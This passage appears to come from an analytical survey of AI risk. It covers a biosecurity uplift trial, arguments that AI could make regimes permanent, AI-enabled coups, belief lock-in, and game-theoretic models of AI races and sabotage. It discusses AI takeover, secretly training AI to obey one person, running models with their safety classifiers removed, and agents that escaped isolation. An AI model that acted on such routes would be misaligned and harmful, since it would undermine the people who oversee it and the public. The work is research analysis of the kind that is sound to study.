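But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given how few people succeeded, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean that AI hurts) to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.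 Still, it makes a very large effect from those models look unlikely.

The tasks were easier than actually making a virus in one important way. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials or carry out the whole process from start to finish, so even those who succeeded had not shown they could make a virus on their own.

AI helps much more with work done on a computer than with hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The usual explanation is that hands-on work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work themselves.

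Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, think this is only part of the explanation. They re-examined the trial's records for one task that began with a purely computational step. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting that step right, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed in the laboratory. That low rate suggests that most of them failed at the practical work. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had then used the wrong materials or method. Only 29 had started with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%. The AI models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

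This makes the trial less reassuring, though it doesn't show that novices with newer models would succeed. Seventeen of those 29 people had a workable plan and still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at only one task, and another trial would be needed to measure how much better advice helps in the laboratory. Some of the same researchers work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the low success rate on a hard sequence of tasks may be the wrong measure of the risk.

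Hong and colleagues also ran the AI models without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to block dangerous requests. Anyone can run an open-weight model that way, so the trial is a better guide to what open models can do for a novice than to what a commercial chatbot will do. If the closed models of 2026 do give better advice and open models stay a few months behind, people will soon be able to get that advice without a filter. Epoch and AISI haven't published a comparable estimate of the delay for biology, where it could be longer or shorter.

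## The case that AI could make values and regimes permanent

Tyrannies have always ended, but people who worry about value lock-in think AI could make one permanent. The fullest version of their argument is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They first look at what has brought down past regimes.

### What has ended regimes

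Some regimes fell to foreigners. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost World War II, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

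Rulers also grow old and die. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, gives the example of North Korea, where each new leader differed from the last in personality, health and competence despite the regime's efforts to stay the same. But death may matter less than these cases suggest. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would keep power only four years longer if nobody aged.

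New technology changes what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Some regimes also fall to their own people, especially when soldiers join a revolt or stand aside.

Advanced AI could weaken all four causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and software doesn't age. A society that had already invented everything important would face no more upheavals from new inventions. A ruler with an army of loyal machines wouldn't have to worry about mutiny. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that AGI would make very long-lasting institutions feasible, not that anyone will build one. To build one, someone would have to preserve a detailed record of the institution's values, get AI systems to carry out those values faithfully, and protect those systems from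 disruption.

### Preserving the record

Writing preserves values badly because it leaves many questions unanswered. The Bible, for example, doesn't record enough of its writers' views to settle what they would have thought about gene editing, and nobody can ask them now. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind to consult, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had spent years questioning the founders about borderline cases.

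A computer would store that mind as bits, and bits occasionally go wrong. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and regularly repair any that disagrees with the majority. Suppose a stored bit fails with probability p of one in a million per year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²,

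or about three in a trillion.

Repairing the copies matters as much as making them. Over a million years, a single unrepaired bit has a 63% chance of failing. Three unrepaired copies do worse, with a 69% chance that at least two fail. If someone repairs the three copies every year, the chance of losing the bit over the same period is about three in a million.

But an AI model with about 60 billion parameters might need a trillion bits, so even with three copies of each bit, about three would go wrong every year. With five copies, there would be one error every 100,000 years, and with seven, one about every 29 billion years. Other error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

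The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. A meteor could destroy every copy in a data centre, so an institution would have to keep its copies far apart. That seems easy enough, and Finnveden and colleagues are right to treat this step as solid.

### Why interpretation is harder to preserve

Suppose a constitution gives every citizen one vote, and people later learn to copy their minds. Even a perfectly preserved text might not settle whether a thousand copies of one woman get a thousand votes. Backups of the text can be used to correct a flipped bit, but they cannot resolve this question because there is no earlier answer to restore. A majority vote among many AI systems would not help either if the same bad argument persuaded them all.

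Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI system's values might change because it is running correctly and has learned something new. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs about the world, and the values of AI systems may be too.

The main proposed remedy is to keep the original AI system and restart it whenever a hard question arises. The restarted system would know only what it had been built with and the facts of the case. The institution could start several copies, give them the facts in different orders and let them argue. It could also have less-informed copies supervise those that had learned more, and regularly reset any system doing routine work. If some idea kept corrupting the systems, the institution could forbid anyone to think about it or, in the extreme,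 halt philosophy and technology altogether.

Stagnation would probably keep a regime stable, but a regime that stopped inventing things too early would be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues are therefore especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since a stagnant society could do that. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years if no aliens interfere. They say they can't rule out every source of drift, and they are less certain of the AI systems' loyalty than of the other steps.

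The regime would also need loyal AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it would only have to solve an easier version of the alignment problem to get them. The systems would need only human-level ability and roughly the right values, and they could be slow and expensive because the regime could ban faster rivals. If people fail to solve even this version before AGI spreads, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge.

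*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI won't be used to trample on other countries, raises a further difficulty. AI systems help build their successors, so the guarantee would have to carry over from each generation to the next, and developers already struggle to steer one generation reliably. Developers would also have to give up much of their ability to change a system's goals, which is one of their main protections against accidents.

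### Preventing disruption

A regime that kept copies of everything it needed around the world could survive any local disaster. Even a large asteroid does most of its global damage by throwing up dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, which machines running on nuclear power don't need.

Rebels are a greater danger, and the regime could respond by assigning an AI guard to every person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers about as powerful as a human brain. At that price, guarding eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the slower rate, the annual cost would fall below $20 trillion within twenty years, and AI might by then have made the world much richer.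 The regime probably wouldn't need to watch everyone this closely, because it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

They doubt this step mainly because of hacking, since a flaw that would do limited damage in a divided world might bring down a centralised one. This doubt looks more serious after 2026, when agents that OpenAI meant to isolate found a way to work together.

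### From lock-in to path-dependence

MacAskill is now much more willing to believe that events this century could shape the long-run future than when he argued against the hinge claim. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he replies to people who think that the effects of anything short of extinction will fade over millions of years.

MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" too narrow because it suggests a state that nobody can escape, whereas rulers might be able to change course at any time and simply never want to. He prefers "persistent path-dependence". An event has persistent path-dependent effects if it could easily have gone differently, and if its results last for a substantial part of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make the future better or worse. Suppose either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after building superintelligence. The winner's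 system of government might change many times over the next thousand years, yet the distant future could still be better or worse because of who won.

He adds that anyone who wants to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the long-run future already accepts something similar. The AI systems would probably build a large civilisation of their own, so calling the takeover a disaster means judging that civilisation worse than a human one. If people can compare an AI civilisation with a human one, it's hard to see why they could never compare two human regimes.

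Several of MacAskill's mechanisms would give people more control over the future. The first is an AI-enforced constitution, which he compares to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court. Another is immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Governments might also design new beings to share their values, which would leave a dictator with little need for a secret police. People could also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, might make himself incapable of doubt.

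Other developments could reduce the threats to whoever was in control. There could be nothing left to invent, one power could dominate all the others, or defence could become so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving. MacAskill thinks the last of these might happen in space, where the first group to settle a star system might be able to hold it for ever.

A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. If it could secure itself for 10 years, it might use that time to develop the means to last another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 17 such periods, the regime would have lasted 1.3 million years. But it would also have to become extremely good at surviving each period. With a 90% chance each time, it would have only a 17% chance of getting that far, while with a 99% chance it would have an 84% chance.

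MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He gives the figure as his own view and doesn't derive it, so it mainly reflects how seriously he takes these mechanisms. Much of the estimate depends on fast AI progress. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three.

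### Seizing power with AI

In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union and failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Anyone attempting a coup today still needs many people to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove that need in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to obey him, then wait for the army to adopt them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan the coup, hack opponents and design weapons.

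A successful coup would not be lock-in, because the new dictator might step down or change his mind. But MacAskill thinks someone who seized control of the whole world would probably entrench his power and would be unlikely to reconsider his values, since he would never have to listen to a critic. MacAskill also worries that people who become dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.

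The plotters would have to trust AI systems with the decisive work while removing many of the people who could have kept those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, the plotters might put AI in power instead of themselves. Better alignment would reduce that risk for the plotters, so it could increase the danger of a permanent human dictatorship, as it could with other kinds of misuse.

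### Narrowing beliefs by accident

Beliefs could also become fixed without anyone intending it. AI models learn from what people write, people pick up ideas from the models, and developers train new models on what those people write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could entrench false or harmful beliefs.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate some quantity, such as the height of a mountain. Each person keeps taking measurements with random errors. The AI combines everybody's opinions and reports the result. People treat its report as independent evidence, though it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

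What happens depends on how much weight the AI gives each person's opinion, λ₁, and how much weight each person gives the AI's, λ₂. The group locks in a false estimate if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

Above this threshold, each pass through the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions. That weight grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so the errors in the early measurements never disappear. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, crossing the threshold takes only a little more than a tenth of full trust in each direction.

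Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks. For example, a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. Models can also learn from sources other than people's opinions, and people can check facts for themselves.

The researchers then ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions on four questions taken from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an "authority" that had read all their opinions, and the people consulted it each round. On every question, their opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but it's weak evidence about humans because one model played everyone and nobody could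 encounter new facts.

The best evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues' analysis of WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing mainly on ideas related to morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

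They also checked whether the trend in variety turned downward when the site switched to an updated model, as it should if newer models were feeding people's ideas back to them. On their main measure, it did after all three updates they could study. When they followed the heaviest users individually, the estimated effect of updates on variety was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two.

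This is limited support for the feedback loop. Something else might have changed when the models did, and the researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may also have started asking about a narrower range of subjects without changing their beliefs. A year of data can't show whether any narrowing would be permanent.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also considers the influence of developers. In its simulations, values that a developer writes into an AI system keep pulling subcultures towards the centre, even when people influence each other only weakly. Lock-in also spreads further when it starts with the best-connected people. These results come from models of society, so they show what might happen but give little evidence of how likely it is.

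### Whether competition keeps values changing

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and imposes its values forever. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition gradually selects the values best at surviving and spreading. A central authority strong enough to prevent the second could bring about the first. Hanson thinks values would converge much faster under such an authority than through competition, and that MacAskill overlooks this danger in his own proposals.

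Hanson also denies that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can survive for centuries while their values change, and software lasts indefinitely but "consistently rots". He thinks only a very sudden leap in AI capability would let one power take over the world, and he doubts this will happen.

Finnveden and colleagues would agree that immortality isn't enough, which is why they rely on restarts, supervision and testing. An institution's software would also rot less if the institution slowed the changes around it. Still, Hanson doubts that an AI system's values can be kept separate from everything else it learns, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that this might be impossible. The two sides mainly disagree about whether these checks would catch every change that mattered.

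Competition between societies is a harder objection to answer, because even a government with complete control at home could be attacked from outside. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), thinks technology could remove most other causes of change, including death, natural disasters and the limits on what governments can monitor. But he calls his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in it.

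He suggests three ways this threat might disappear. The first country to automate research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months and conquer or outgrow its rivals. The great powers might agree to divide the galaxy among themselves. Or settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody would attack them.

All three are speculative. The first requires AI progress fast enough to create such a lead, and the second requires powers to keep an agreement for longer than they have kept any treaty so far. The third requires a lasting advantage for defenders. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches protected defenders only until attackers found new methods, but he thinks advanced technology might make the advantage last.

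Finnveden and colleagues also reply that competition might continue without changing anyone's values. Today, a society that prizes conquest may produce better generals than one that prizes prayer. If both could build equally good AI generals, their values would matter less to who won. But their values would still affect how much each spent on its army, so the reply weakens the objection without refuting it.

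One of MacAskill's readers asked whether several immortal rulers with conflicting values would bring back natural selection. Karnofsky accepts that this could happen, but thinks the result might be predictable. Competition could fill the galaxy with hardworking, aggressive beings that do little except gather resources. He distinguishes this future from two others, one in which governments lock in whatever they like and one that remains unpredictable. If events this century decide which of the three we get, he argues, the century is enormously important even if nobody's values become permanent.

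That argument succeeds only if people can influence which future they get. Nobody chose to have farming replace hunting and gathering, or to have large states follow. If competition will lead to the same outcome whatever anyone does now, people this century have no special influence over it, even if they can predict it.

Karnofsky, and Finnveden and colleagues, also argue that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a free society has to avoid it every year and a single failure would be permanent. If the chance of lock-in is one in 1,000 each year, the chance of it happening within 1,000 years is 63%. But this assumes that a locked-in regime never ends. If such regimes also collapsed at a rate of one in 1,000 a year, the world would spend only about half its time under one. The argument also does little to show that this century is especially important, because the lock-in could happen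 centuries from now.

Karnofsky says that most of his case doesn't need lock-in, though the stronger of his two claims about the century does.

### Whether locking in good values would be good

One possible response is to lock in good values before somebody locks in bad ones. Most people would welcome a permanent end to slavery, and a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation might be necessary for anyone to have a long future. Finnveden and colleagues note that stopping bad values from taking over later may require some stability. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people might have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

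Every group tends to think its own values are the good ones. MacAskill observes that leaving the future open can look reckless both to a democrat who fears that fascists might one day win and to a fascist who fears democracy. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a method for making AI systems respect a principle indefinitely would work just as well for a malicious principle. Developing the method for a good purpose would therefore also bring a bad lock-in closer.

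People who want to do good could also end moral progress by accident. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances when older scientists die and others with better ideas replace them. If morality advances the same way, parents who design their children to share their moral views would preserve the mistakes in those views along with the insights.

One compromise would be to protect a process instead of its results. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made through processes it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then spends centuries working out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson's objection is strongest against this proposal, because an authority that could make the whole world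 wait for centuries could probably also dictate the conclusions of the reflection.

Enforcing even a good constitution could involve restarting, testing and deleting enormous numbers of AI systems, which might do harm if those systems can suffer. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this but think developers might be able to design systems that such treatment wouldn't hurt.

Formation Research suggests making digital rulers less durable, for example by adding random errors to them or forcing them to restart at regular intervals. The group admits that errors would also make the systems worse at everything else. Restarts could easily make a regime more durable, because Finnveden and colleagues describe returning an AI system to its original values as a way to keep a regime from changing. Restarts would help only if someone outside the regime controlled them and could use the interruption to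 replace the ruler.

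## The case that rivalry leads to disaster: the security dilemma

In a security dilemma, governments can end up in a war or a reckless race even if they only want to be safe. They need not want power over everyone, as the would-be dictators of the last chapter do.

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Because no higher authority protects states from one another, each has to provide for its own safety, usually by building up its power. Its neighbours can't be sure that it will never use that power against them, so they build up theirs. Herz pointed out that this can happen even if people aren't aggressive by nature, because uncertainty about what others intend is enough to cause it.

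In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that whether the dilemma is severe or mild in a given period depends mostly on two variables. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence. If it does, even a small lead in weapons is frightening, and a government that waits to see what its neighbour does may respond too late. If defence has the advantage, every state can be safe at once. The second variable is whether anyone can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A state that builds forts doesn't alarm its neighbours, because forts can't be used to invade, but tanks can be used either to hold a border or to cross it. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike.

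### Where AI falls

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI often favours the attacker. This is plausible for hacking and biology. A hacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to close them all, and a new virus can spread while factories are still making the vaccine.

The political scientist James Fearon expects the opposite on the battlefield. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that better surveillance and targeting should mostly help the defender, because an attacking army has to cross open ground to take territory. Even hacking might discourage attacks, because a general who suspects that the enemy has hacked his computers will hesitate to launch a complicated operation. But Fearon allows that a state could gain a lot, at least for a while,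 if it could disable its enemy's command systems and protect its own.

Jervis thought nuclear weapons had much the same effect as an advantage for defence, even though nobody can defend a city against them. A state that can always retaliate can deter an attack without being able to stop it. How dangerous an AI rivalry would be therefore depends heavily on whether AI could take away the ability to retaliate.

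Defensive AI looks very hard to distinguish from offensive AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the Kreps and Brundage volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Software that runs a supply chain can also direct a swarm of drones, so a government can pass off military work as civilian. Inspectors could catch this only by looking so closely that they would learn that government's industrial and military secrets.

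Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for AI in general but make an exception for a project to build superintelligence. It would need very large data centres that satellites can see, and because nobody would be using the product yet, inspecting the project would give away little else. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less computing power. Companies also fill very large data centres with work for ordinary customers, so a photograph of the building doesn't reveal its purpose. Even a visible project would look threatening, since a superintelligence able to protect one country's networks could presumably break into another's.

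### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure to cut corners. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses how many precautions to take, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. How much teams mind losing can vary, up to the point where a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

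More hostility between the teams can make a disaster more likely. Adding teams can too, especially if willingness to take risks matters more than skill. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

Better information can also raise the danger. Suppose two teams are as hostile as possible, and each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both take complete precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%. If each also knows the other's, it is 42%.

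The reason is that teams gain too little from skipping precautions to make it worthwhile when they don't know who is ahead. Suppose instead that both know one team is ahead by 0.3. The team behind will drop every precaution to catch up, so the leader must lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can take complete precautions and still win.

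The result is not fully general. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, 67% when each team knows only its own, and still 67% when each also knows its rival's.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that players who fall behind take more risks. Players' risk-taking also depended on what the opponent did and how the first round went. But the experiment is weak evidence about what governments would do. The researchers found these patterns in analyses they had not planned in advance, and each player's risky choices endangered only that player, whereas a government that cuts corners on AI endangers everyone.

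### Three games

Unlike the teams in that model, governments can choose whether to race. Suppose two governments each choose between restraint and racing to superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. If one races alone and nothing goes wrong, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average. A catastrophe gives both −100.

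If racing alone carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the lone racer can expect

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.

The table gives each government's expected payoff for three different beliefs about the risk.

| Risk if one races, and if both do | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2% | 6 | 8.9 | −1 | 2.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
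| 5%, 8% | 6 | 4.5 | −5 | −3.4 | Trust dilemma |
| 5%, 12% | 6 | 4.5 | −5 | −7.6 | Restraint is always best |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Each side would therefore have a reason to cheat on an agreement to hold back.

In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it fears the other won't. With the figures in the table, a government should hold back if it is at least 52% sure that its rival will do the same.

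If a race between two sides carries a 12% risk of disaster, a government should stay out even if it knows its rival is racing. The danger added by joining would outweigh the benefit of an even chance of winning.

Each government's choice therefore depends on how much risk it believes in. With these payoffs, starting a race makes sense only if a government puts the risk of racing alone below about 3.6%. Informed people could easily estimate the risk as higher or lower than that, just as Carlsmith's estimate of a related risk varied widely depending on a few disputed premises.

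The two governments may also estimate the risks differently. One that puts them at 1% and 2% will race whatever its rival does. If the rival puts them at 5% and 8%, it will wish nobody had started but race anyway. If it puts them at 5% and 12%, it will stay out, and the less worried government will have decided for both, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. In the example above, a 15% risk would make starting a race irrational. But if the risk stayed at 15% however many countries raced, countries would still face a trust dilemma, because one that joined late would not increase the risk and might win.

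### Racing to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". If he is right, whoever builds it first could dictate terms to everyone else, and he would prefer that to be a coalition of democracies. If the most careful country drops out, the others can keep going. Advocates of racing also hope that a big lead would leave time for safety work. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, which supports this hope, a leader who is far enough ahead can take complete precautions.

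Katzke and Futerman reply that a big lead would bring a different danger. If superintelligence could defeat any army, a rival falling hopelessly behind would have a strong motive to attack before the leader finished. It might refrain if it thought it could still win, but then the leader would have no comfortable margin for safety. It might also refrain if it didn't know how much was at stake, but a country that unaware wouldn't be racing. Keeping the project secret would avoid the problem, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Rivals could also erase the lead by stealing the research, and would have more reason to use force if they couldn't.

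They add two more dangers. A superintelligence would probably have to improve very quickly to pull ahead of every other army and AI system, and methods of controlling it are most likely to fail during that rapid improvement. If people did keep control of it, the few in charge could stage a coup of the kind described in the last chapter, so a democracy that raced to protect itself from foreign autocrats might become an autocracy itself.

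This is a good objection to anyone who expects superintelligence to win wars outright and still thinks racing is safe. But it doesn't show that governments will hold back, as an example from Katzke and Futerman illustrates. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build one, although they know it might destroy humanity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the same reasoning, in which officials accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse.

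Katzke and Futerman see an agreement as the way out, because if both sides hold back, neither has to choose between those risks. They think checks on such an agreement needn't be perfect, since a state in a trust dilemma only has to be confident enough that its rival is holding back. The confidence it needs depends on the payoffs. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10, a joint race 1, racing alone 2 and being left behind 0, so a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will. The state in the worked example needed 52%. If the prize for winning looks large, imperfect checks may not be enough.

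### What the models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two countries develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated, riskier one. The first to succeed gets A, and the other gets B. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x of beating one that accelerates, where x is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

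(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is a country's average gain from accelerating alone. If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and the cautious country has a 30% chance of coming first, this gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Both countries accelerate if c is less than 16, and they are in a trust dilemma if it is more.

In this model, a country always accelerates if it expects its rival to, because one reckless country already exposes both to the full danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies could change if both countries accelerating were riskier than only one doing so, as in the worked example.

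They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Suppose that, until it arrives, both countries do better at the baseline pace than if both accelerated. Each can then deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently after the first violation. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because a country that cheats can then expect to lose the benefits of cooperation for many rounds. Agreements would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI seemed far away, which is also when governments would see the least need for them.

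*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first, and each makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play can have the opposite effect in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so it isn't a dependable remedy. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse and misalignment.

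*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, concerns two companies instead of two countries. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in his newsletter (*Import AI 468*). The more the companies advance AI, the higher the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company is unsure whether its rival is rational, meaning that the rival would stop if it saw the company stop. With little trust, both race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever.

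Greater transparency doesn't always help the two companies. If each can quickly see whether the other has stopped, stopping first becomes less risky, but so does waiting for the other to stop first. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore ruin an agreement to stop early, and only very fast detection restores it.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can be harmful, but for a different reason. The teams in their model can't stop, so they can use what they know about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. When developers can stop or slow down, secrecy can be worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a moderate pace. That suggests governments should focus on helping each side check whether the other is keeping its promises,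 rather than on publishing every detail of who is ahead.

### Sabotage and preventive war

Rivals might rely on threats instead of trust. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and because every state would expect this, none would try. The saboteurs could first use covert hacking to spoil a training run and, if that failed, physically attack data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

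At its most extreme, sabotage becomes preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for this kind of reason, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and Brundage volume, cites Japan in 1941 as a case where desperation led a state into a disastrous war. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they were about to decisively lose the race to AGI. Or they might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them.

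In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat of sabotage would be believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could attack hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. One reply is that saboteurs need only delay the leader, which a hacker might do by quietly corrupting one important training run. But a small attack would cause only a short delay, and a company that discovered it would guard its next run more closely.

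Detection is a bigger problem. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that a very large project would be hard to hide, but a rival that knows a data centre exists may still not know how close its engineers are to superintelligence. Mazarr doubts that any government would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. The victim of sabotage would also be unsure what had happened, because a training run could fail because of foreign hackers, an ordinary bug or, after the events of 2026, the company's own agents. A government that couldn't tell which wouldn't know whom to retaliate against.

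There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack, because AI systems improve step by step and each step looks much like the one before. Mueller's work on deterrence offers the partial reply that a precise red line encourages a rival to go right up to it, while a vague one may keep the rival further away. But a vague line is also easier to cross by accident. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the long, uncertain one before AGI arrives, so faster and more open progress might make war less likely. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is itself the danger, because it leads developers to neglect safety. Kreps's proposal also depends on the racers being open with each other, whereas *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will make them more secretive.

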